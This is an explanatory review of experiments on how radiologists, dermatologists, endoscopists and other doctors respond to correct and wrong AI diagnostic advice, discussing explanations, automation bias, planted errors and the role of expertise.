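Researchers in the United States compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice in an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. One kind used boxes drawn around the part of the chest X-ray that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The other used a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the X-ray being read. The researchers had made up the advice and the explanations, but told the physicians that the AI performed about as well as experts.

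Every physician read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The researchers chose those two at random for each physician, so every X-ray appeared with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. This avoids the problem of unequal cases that affected the mammography experiment.

| Explanation | Right with correct advice (%) | Right with wrong advice (%) |
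|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 92.8 | 23.6 |
| Similar case | 85.3 | 26.1 |

On one X-ray, which showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone, 97% of the physicians were right when the advice was correct, but only 23% were right when it wrongly suggested thickening of the lining around the lung. Differences in difficulty can't explain that gap, because both figures are for the same X-ray. But the physicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so it is again unclear how much of the gap comes from correct advice helping them and how much from wrong advice misleading them.

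When the advice was correct, the boxes clearly helped more than the similar cases. When it was wrong, the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be chance, partly because few readings had wrong advice. Even if the full difference is real, the boxes would give better average accuracy unless the AI were wrong in about three-quarters of cases.

When the advice came with a box, the physicians spent about four seconds less considering it and were quicker to agree, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that the boxes did not simply help them check the advice. The physicians did not rate the boxed advice as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed that it influenced them more.

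### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation helps a doctor catch errors only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of cases, and its explanation seems sound in 90% of the cases it gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. An explanation that seems sound should then raise the doctor's confidence in the prediction only from 70% to 75%, while one that seems poor should lower it to 44%. A doctor who treats a sound-seeming explanation as strong confirmation will follow too many wrong predictions.

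Explanations can seem sound even when the diagnosis is wrong, because they often describe something that is really in the image. For example, the AI may draw a box around a real shadow that it has mistaken for pneumonia. The doctor can confirm that the shadow is there, but that doesn't show that pneumonia caused it. If she had already seen the shadow, the box adds no evidence, and counting the shadow twice is the same mistake that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists' use of AI probabilities.

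*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI was a real model, but the researchers chose the cases so that it was right in 70% of them. Three radiologists scored how much of each explanation was factually correct, regardless of whether the AI's finding was right.

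Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who saw only written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Wrong advice was most persuasive when the written explanation was mostly true, and participants were then about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

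This is partly because the model first predicted a finding and then wrote an explanation for it, in language learned from radiologists' reports. It therefore justified wrong predictions in the same professional style as correct ones. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and the radiologists still rated its explanations highly for factual correctness.

The persuasive effect of text also helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants with text were then about six points more accurate than those with heat maps or both, since they were more willing to accept the advice. Combining text and heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, meaning a good explanation for a correct finding or a poor one for a wrong finding. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But a hospital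 can't count on that match, because the AI would have to detect its own errors, and then it wouldn't need a doctor to catch them.

Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations are safest. On average, participants ranked the AI with written explanations highest and the one with heat maps lowest. They also thought the heat-map AI was 17% less accurate than the text one, although the two were equally accurate.

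Explanations had mixed effects in other experiments. In *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with explanations that scored the nodule's features and sometimes showed examples. The explanations made them more accurate when the AI was right and more likely to err when it was wrong. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding a heat map brought them to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

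Some of this disagreement may come from how often the AI was wrong in each study. An explanation that persuades doctors to follow the AI will look beneficial in any experiment where all the advice is correct, such as *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Some worked without AI, while others saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Any errors in the advice were GPT-4's own, not planted by the researchers. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little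 or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to radiologists being better able to spot flawed advice, but the figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its answer in well over 60% of readings with the list, about 30% with step-by-step reasoning and 28% with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning therefore made them no less likely to repeat an error than the plain diagnosis did.

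The comparison is also rough, because the model made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases. It was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the plain diagnosis, so some of the gain may come from more accurate advice. When the researchers kept only cases where the model was right in all formats or wrong in all formats, the reasoning had no significant benefit, but this excluded cases where the advice might have mattered most.

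### Real errors picked out for a test

More recent experiments have used real errors from commercial systems and compared the same doctors with and without the AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women for whom it had raised false alarms.

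On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. Eye tracking suggests that they searched less thoroughly with the AI, though their rate of fixations (pauses of the gaze) fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

The readers were more accurate with the AI even on the healthy women it wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them with it and only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm unaided but only two did so with the AI. The software had marked three regions on it, but with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

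Something other than the AI's advice might explain part of both changes. Everyone read without AI first, so if readers became less inclined to call women back at the second reading, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women whatever the AI showed them. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers also acknowledge that the readers had little experience with AI and that the study included only one company's software.

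In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading mammograms with AI support detected cancer more accurately, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Looking less at unmarked areas therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but it would when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found that false alarms did influence less experienced readers. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at those places in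 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans rose from nine to 21. The ratings of the three very experienced readers did not change significantly.

The same AI also helped the inexperienced readers find aneurysms. They found 69% without it and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

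Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, again tested deliberately wrong advice, using 15 invented breast cases. Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of the findings, not images, along with a correct or an incorrect estimate of the cancer risk. Among those early in their training, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3% with correct estimates to 45.3% with incorrect ones. Among advanced trainees, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. Each case appeared with both kinds of estimate, so differences between the cases can't explain the drop, but as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, nobody worked without advice.

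### First impressions and the number of errors

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a misleading impression of its accuracy. An AI that is wrong in 30% of cases gets ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. A radiologist who began with no idea of the AI's accuracy could reasonably have estimated it at about 92% after those ten cases, but it was only 70% in the cases that followed. Kim and colleagues likewise showed their readers five correct findings, to build trust, before a test in which half the scans had a false alarm. Some of the reliance these experiments measured was therefore a sensible response to the evidence the doctors had.

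A test that first builds doctors' trust in an AI is a reasonable model of one real danger, that an AI may work well for months and then deteriorate after a software update or a change of mammography machine. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser's warning that even experienced colleagues might overlook this once they are used to good performance. But such a test probably exaggerates how readily doctors follow an AI whose record they know accurately.

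But a high error rate may also make doctors more cautious, if they notice the mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and participants' trust in it fell during the survey, although each participant saw only three examinations. The trainees tested by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues rated their confidence in the estimates at a median of 4 out of 5 when the estimates were correct and 2 when they were wrong. The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the correct ones, so they may have been easier to recognise than a typical AI error.

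Planted errors can also fall on different cases from an AI's real errors. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was mostly wrong on cases the pathologists also got wrong, so there were few correct diagnoses to overturn. When researchers attach a wrong answer to an easy image, the doctor is more likely to have a correct diagnosis to abandon, but also more likely to notice the error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments as grounds for further research, not as demonstrated effects.

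The argument for planting errors is that real ones are too rare. In the lung trial, 5,264 assisted readings produced only 34 in which the pathologist had been right and the AI was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms each and obtained 324 readings with wrong advice. If their AI had erred as rarely as the one in the lung trial, each radiologist would have had to read about 520 mammograms to produce as many. Researchers can also assign planted errors at random, unlike real ones, and because they use old or invented cases, the wrong advice harms no patients.

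A planted-error test can therefore estimate how readily doctors follow wrong advice, but not how often they will receive it. A hospital could predict the harm by multiplying the first figure by its own AI's error rate if doctors treated rare errors like common ones, but they may not. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cases when the disease they are looking for is rarer. If the same applies to an AI's mistakes, doctors will catch a smaller share of them in a hospital where the AI is nearly always right than in an experiment where it is wrong in a third of cases.

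## Skin lesions and colon polyps: how expertise changes the response to advice

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions than novices did, but it was unclear why. Experts may be better at spotting bad advice, more accurate to begin with, or more reluctant to change their minds. Several studies of the skin, bowel, gullet and ear recorded both unaided and assisted diagnoses, which makes it easier to distinguish these explanations. In most, experienced doctors gained less from the AI. They had fewer errors to correct and were often slower to adopt the AI's answer, but there is little evidence that they were better at recognising wrong advice.

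### Seven kinds of pigmented skin lesion

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, ran an online experiment with 302 people from 41 countries. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Participants diagnosed magnified photographs of pigmented lesions, choosing among three malignant and four benign diagnoses. For each image, they gave a diagnosis, saw one form of computer support and then answered again.

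When the AI gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Participants did not improve when the AI gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, which can't distinguish one benign diagnosis from another. They also did not improve when the AI showed them similar images with known diagnoses, although they spent about 16 seconds on these images and only five on the seven probabilities.

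Tschandl and colleagues conclude that people with AI support were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Their figures support this for groups of readers whose answers they pooled with the AI's, but not for individuals. Assisted readers averaged 77.0%, about the same as the AI's average of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. The AI's overall accuracy of 80.3% isn't comparable with the readers' because more than half of its test images were ordinary moles, whereas the readers saw equal numbers of each diagnosis. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer AI. With its help, 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80% on the same seven diagnoses, and the AI alone reached 81%.

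More experienced clinicians gained less from AI advice in both experiments. The newer AI improved the least competent clinicians by 17 points, the middle group by 12 and the most competent by 6. Among Tschandl and colleagues' participants, the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18). The least experienced changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years of experience.

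The experts' gain also depended on their confidence, which the researchers inferred from how quickly the experts gave their first answer. Experts gained 13.4 points on images where they had hesitated and lost 0.7 where they had not. When the AI's top diagnosis contradicted theirs, they changed their answer 54% of the time if they had been unsure and 30% if they had been confident. The least experienced readers tended to change their answer when the AI contradicted them, even if they had been confident.

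Tschandl and colleagues therefore suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. That is a strong recommendation to base on 15 experts, and the margin of error around the 0.7-point loss runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.4. A quick answer may also mean that the lesion was easy, in which case the AI had little to add.

In a second experiment, with 155 participants, the researchers altered the AI's output for two images in each test, moving the highest probability from the right diagnosis to a randomly chosen wrong one. The median participant gained 9.5 points on images with the normal output and lost 6.3 on images with the faulty one. Readers at every level of experience could lose accuracy. But the article doesn't report the loss for each level, and the most experienced group had only 14 members, so the experiment can't show whether experts resisted the faulty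 output better. A randomly chosen wrong diagnosis may also be easier to reject than a real AI error, which is more likely to resemble the right answer.

### Primary care doctors with little to lose

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people whose training differed much more. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether skin marks were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. In the other, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph, with up to three guesses. Everyone judged 12 images, and the AI was right on about ten of them. Its prediction came with a confidence level and, for some participants, a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

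The table shows how many percentage points the public's accuracy changed with the AI.

| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Overall, the public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, well short of the AI's 83.3%. Written explanations led people to follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations still produced the largest average gain because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With these figures, a written explanation would do worse than the prediction alone only if the AI were wrong in more than about 42% of cases.

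The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors. Xu explains in the article that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's advice against their training, whereas non-experts may form their initial opinion from the AI's explanation.

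That may be true, but the experiment can't show it, because the doctors had few correct diagnoses to lose. Unaided, their first guess was right in only 11.5% of cases. If they were about as accurate on the images that the AI got wrong, following every wrong prediction would have lowered their accuracy on those images by only 11.5 points. The public's accuracy could have fallen about six times as far. A doctor who is wrong both before and after the advice shows no change in accuracy, whether she ignored the advice or adopted it.

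With the AI's help, the doctors' first guess was right in 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. One of their three guesses was right in about 60% of cases, up from 16% without the AI, so they seem to have often listed the AI's suggestion below their own, even when it was correct.

Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone. It improved their first guesses by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for a prediction with a written explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

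Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors and the public did different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. They therefore gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. For example, the share of "deferential" participants, those who were wrong on every image the AI got wrong, was about seven percentage points higher among the students (p = 0.037).

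That measure also counts people who are simply inaccurate. A doctor who is right 11.5% of the time and never looks at the AI's output has a 78% chance of being wrong on both images that the AI misjudged, and would then be counted as "deferential". For a member of the public who is right 70% of the time, the chance is 9%. The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' finding that deferential people were less accurate unaided, since inaccurate people are more likely to meet the definition.

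### Colon polyps and an AI that sometimes gave no answer

A better test of expertise gives more and less experienced doctors the same task, with both groups making enough correct diagnoses on their own that advice could overturn some. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 endoscopists this way. Ten were experts with at least five years of colonoscopy experience, and 11 had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. They watched 504 short videos, each of a growth in the bowel, and judged whether the growth was an adenoma, a kind that can turn into cancer. Laboratory analysis of the tissue was the reference standard.

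In the first session, the AI only drew a box around the growth. In the second, at least two weeks later, it also displayed a diagnosis, which could change from moment to moment. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

Reverberi and colleagues conclude that endoscopists using the AI outperformed both endoscopists alone and the AI alone, which would be complementarity. But this conclusion depends on how one scores the growths for which the AI gave no clear diagnosis.

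| How the AI's output was scored | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|
| Endoscopists' interpretation, unclear outputs left out | 84.9 |
| Software's interpretation, unclear outputs left out | 84.5 |
| Software's interpretation, unclear outputs count as errors | 79.3 |
| Endoscopists' interpretation, unclear outputs count as errors | 72.9 |

The assisted endoscopists were more accurate than the AI only if its unclear outputs count as errors. Counting them that way is defensible because the researchers also counted an endoscopist's "uncertain" as an error. But endoscopists gave that answer in only about 2% of readings, while they found the AI's output unclear in 14%. Guessing at random for those growths would have raised the AI's accuracy from 72.9% to about 80%, the same as the assisted endoscopists. The experiment therefore shows that assistance made the endoscopists more accurate, but it does not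 clearly show complementarity.

The paper compares the odds of a correct diagnosis with and without the AI, but it doesn't report how often each group followed right and wrong advice. An odds ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it made correct diagnoses less likely.

| Odds with AI ÷ odds without AI | Experts | Less experienced |
|---|---|---|
| All growths | 1.15 | 1.61 |
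| AI right | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| AI wrong | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Wrong advice lowered the experts' accuracy more than that of the less experienced. With these ratios, if both groups had been right unaided on half of the growths that the AI misjudged, wrong advice would have brought the experts down to 31% and the less experienced down to 39%. The confidence intervals for the two ratios (0.37 to 0.54 and 0.54 to 0.75) meet only at 0.54, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two groups' responses to right advice were too similar to tell apart.

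Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts preferred a false alarm to a missed adenoma, and so readily accepted the AI's suggestion of an adenoma even when it was wrong. The results fit this explanation, because with the AI the experts found more adenomas but did not correctly clear more harmless growths, whereas the less experienced endoscopists improved at both. The experts may have doubted some of the wrong advice but followed it anyway because removing a harmless growth seemed less risky than missing an adenoma. Such caution looks like poor judgement when accuracy is measured as if both errors were equally bad.

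Endoscopists in both groups could partly tell good advice from bad by how steady the AI's display was. After a disagreement, they adopted its diagnosis 89% of the time when it seemed very confident to them and 28% when its confidence seemed very low. The AI was right in 91% of the readings where it seemed very confident and 67% of those where its confidence seemed very low. The endoscopists' confidence in their own diagnosis mattered less. They adopted the AI's diagnosis 60% of the time when they had been very confident and about 70% when their confidence had been very low. Noticing a flickering label takes little medical knowledge, which may be why beginners could use the AI about as well as experts.

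The readers in Tschandl and colleagues' study used a similar cue. They were more likely to change their diagnosis when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. When they kept their diagnosis, the AI had usually ranked it second or third.

### Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus

In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the lower gullet changes into tissue that can become cancerous. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer and its precursors in videos of the condition, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. There was no washout period between the two readings.

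Across the 1,034 pairs of readings in the published counts, endoscopists using the AI changed 91 diagnoses from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, which raised their accuracy from 68.7% to 74.5%. The AI alone was 85.1% accurate, so the endoscopists using it did not reach complementarity (higher accuracy than either the doctors or the AI alone).

Endoscopists changed 31 of 710 initially correct diagnoses (4.4%) to wrong ones. Twenty of these changes were harmful switches. In the other 11, the AI had agreed with the endoscopist's correct diagnosis. The article's abstract gives the share of initially correct diagnoses that became wrong as 9%, but that figure is the 11 cases divided by all 122 changes.

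The counts also make it possible to calculate take-up for each group.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 71.3% | 67.7% |
| Assisted accuracy | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Take-up of correct advice | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Take-up of wrong advice | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

The experts accepted wrong advice as often as the non-experts did, and they accepted correct advice less often, though that difference could be due to chance. The article reports only four experts, but their 282 readings would fit six people who each watched 47 videos.

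With the AI, the non-experts gained 7.0 points and the experts 2.5, a gap of 4.5 points. About 1.6 points of the gap arose because the experts made fewer mistakes that the AI could correct, and about 2.1 because they accepted fewer of its corrections. The experts were also slightly less likely to switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one on the AI's advice, which narrowed the gap by 0.2. The remaining point or so came from changes that can't be attributed to the advice, such as dropping a correct diagnosis that the AI supported.

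Roser and colleagues attribute that last kind of loss to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine. It is more likely that the experts had second thoughts when they watched the video again, because an expert who wanted to stick to her own judgement would have kept her first diagnosis, which matched the AI's.

Endoscopists rated their confidence from 0 to 9, and it rose on average whether the change was for the better or the worse.

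| Change | Group | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | Experts | 3.77 | 4.94 |
| Wrong to right | Non-experts | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Right to wrong | Experts | 3.10 | 5.10 |
| Right to wrong | Non-experts | 2.65 | 3.10 |

After seeing the AI's advice, the experts were at least as confident in the diagnoses they had changed from right to wrong as in those they had corrected. If that pattern is real, a colleague could not tell from an expert's confidence that the expert had just made a mistake. But the pattern is based on ten such errors, and the rise in confidence in them, from 3.10 to 5.10, was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). The only significant change was the rise in confidence for all corrected diagnoses together, from 3.44 to 4.23.

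### Professors and residents looking at eardrums

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents on 100 images of the ear. The main question was whether each image showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The doctors answered without AI and then, three months later, with an AI that was right on 95 of the images.

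| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Assisted accuracy | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Take-up of correct advice (at least) | 76% | 90% | 82% |
| AI wrong, doctor ended with its answer | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| AI wrong, doctor ended with the right answer | 11 | 14 | 8 |

The last two rows cover only readings where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. With AI, the senior residents overtook the professors, mainly because they accepted more of the AI's corrections.

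The senior residents also accepted more correct advice and less wrong advice than the juniors, as one would expect if experience helped doctors recognise bad advice. However, all the wrong advice concerned the same five images, so one or two of them could have produced most of the difference in how often the two groups accepted it.

Doctors in the ear study gave up 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so wrong advice can't explain most of the losses. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 cases to doctors judging the same image differently three months later.

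### Whether expertise protects

Experts make fewer errors, so they would gain less from AI advice even if it removed the same share of errors from experts and beginners, as it roughly did for senior and junior pathologists in the lung trial. In several other studies, it removed a smaller share of the experts' errors. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI reduced the share of skin cancers that generalists missed from 35.4% to 7.5%, a cut of nearly four-fifths. For expert dermatologists, the share fell only from 15.8% to 13.7%, a cut of about an eighth. Some of the generalists' improvement came from calling more lesions suspicious, since their specificity fell by 6.3 points.

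The cancers that experts miss may also be the hardest ones, which the AI misses too. This explains little of the difference in the Barrett's study, where the AI was right in 70% of the cases that experts got wrong unaided and 75% of those that non-experts got wrong.

The data moderately support the idea that experts change their minds less. In the ear study, professors adopted the AI's answer in 66% of their disagreements with it, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for juniors. The Barrett's experts accepted fewer corrections, and the more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment moved less towards the AI's estimate. The skin experts also made fewer changes, though partly because they would have disagreed with the AI less often. In the colon study, however, the AI influenced experts and non-experts about equally.

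The claim that experts are better at detecting wrong advice has the weakest support. Experts who detect it better should accept less wrong advice without also accepting less correct advice. The senior residents in the ear study did this compared with the juniors, on five images. The Barrett's experts did not, and wrong advice harmed the colon experts' performance more than that of their less experienced colleagues. The advanced trainees in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment resisted estimates that misled beginners, but those estimates were very far off. Martin's analysis of radiologists tentatively suggests that knowing how reliable one's own judgement is may matter more than years of practice.

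An expert who is more accurate than the AI has good reason to change her mind less often. Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers, the AI is right in 85% of cases, and the doctor and the AI make errors independently. A doctor who is right in 95% of cases will be right in 77% of her disagreements with the AI and should usually keep her diagnosis, but a doctor who is right in 70% of cases will be right in only 29% of her disagreements and should usually accept the AI's.

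The experts in the Barrett's and ear studies were less accurate than the AI, so they had less reason to keep their own diagnosis when it disagreed. The Barrett's experts were right in 24% of their disagreements with the AI, hardly more than the non-experts' 22%. The ear professors rejected the AI's answer 26 times, and their final diagnosis was right in 11 of those cases and wrong in 15.

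## Breast screening, from computer prompts to AI trials

In most of the skin, bowel and ear studies, AI helped experienced doctors, though less than it helped beginners. Research on older breast-screening software raised a more worrying possibility, that computer support makes the best readers worse. A later Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women showed that a screening programme can find more cancers when it uses AI, but the trial did not measure how the AI's advice affects a radiologist's own judgement.

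### Prompts with no average effect

In breast screening, readers look at the mammograms of women without symptoms and decide whom to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which US regulators first approved for mammography in the late 1990s, marks regions of the image that might contain a tumour. In the early systems, these marks, called prompts, were only reminders to look and did not indicate whether a region was cancerous.

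Early computer-aided detection (CAD) programs placed many prompts on mammograms. One program, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in an early evaluation but placed an average of two prompts per woman, according to *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). Screening finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000, so a reader would see hundreds of false prompts for every cancer.

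Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening*, tested this program with 50 British readers: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each read the mammograms of 180 women with and without prompts, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Experts who reviewed the earlier mammograms judged that the original readers had missed these 20.

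Average sensitivity was about 78% with and without prompts, and specificity hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues then tried a set of images that favoured the software. Each of the 44 cancers in the set had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the program had marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, but even that difference could be due to chance.

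American radiologists adopted CAD anyway, and by 2008 they used it for 74% of screening mammograms, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*. The study it summarises found no difference in sensitivity, specificity or cancer detection between mammograms read with and without CAD.

### Gains on easier cancers, losses on harder ones

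An average effect near zero could mean that the British readers ignored the prompts, or that the prompts helped in some readings and did harm in others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the 180-woman study to find out. They gave each cancer a difficulty score, the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They also scored each reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases:

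discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who finds 80% of cancers and clears 85% of healthy women scores 0.65, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

The researchers then fitted two regression models, one for readings with prompts and one for readings without. Each model estimated the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a woman whose cancer had a given difficulty. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the prompts. On a plot of these differences, the prompts seemed to help less discriminating readers and hinder the most discriminating ones. Povyakalo and colleagues used the plot to choose dividing lines, at an ability of 0.65 and a difficulty of 50%, and then compared the groups in the raw data.

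| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| **44 less discriminating readers** | | |
| Sensitivity without prompts | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Change with prompts (95% interval) | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) | not given |
| **6 most discriminating readers** | | |
| Sensitivity without prompts | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Change with prompts (95% interval) | not given | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

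The loss is nine times the gain in percentage points, but it applies to far fewer readings. The 44 readers made 1,977 decisions on the easier cancers without prompts, so a gain of 1.6 points is about 32 more cancers found. The six readers made 89 decisions on the harder cancers, so they found about 13 fewer.

The software was also least useful on the harder cancers, where readers most needed help. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. A reader who had found one of the other 11 harder cancers saw no prompt on it.

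### When a missing prompt reassures

Alberdi and colleagues had already studied that situation. They assembled the mammograms of 60 women, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that ImageChecker had failed to mark. Twenty readers judged the images with prompts. Their sensitivity was only 52%, so the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same images without prompts, to see whether the cancers were simply hard to find. The table shows the share of cancers each group recalled. The last column gives the odds of recall with prompts divided by the odds without them.

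| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled with prompts | Recalled without prompts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% | 0.58 |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% | 0.31 |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible. Alberdi and colleagues asked six senior readers to look again, this time knowing where the cancers were, and excluded six cancers as a result. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, the gap was still 33% against 54%.

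They suggest that readers had come to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that the woman was healthy. CAD marked so many harmless features that a mammogram without a mark stood out. A reader might then stop searching early and never see the tumour. Or the reader might see something ambiguous, notice that the software had not marked it, and decide it was harmless. She would then be using the software to help interpret the image, which its makers had not designed it to do.

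Such reassurance can be reasonable. All 20 readers who saw prompts had taken part in the earlier British study, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. They had learned that an unmarked mammogram seldom showed cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers that the software would perform worse. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, but five of those thought the prompts had been more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

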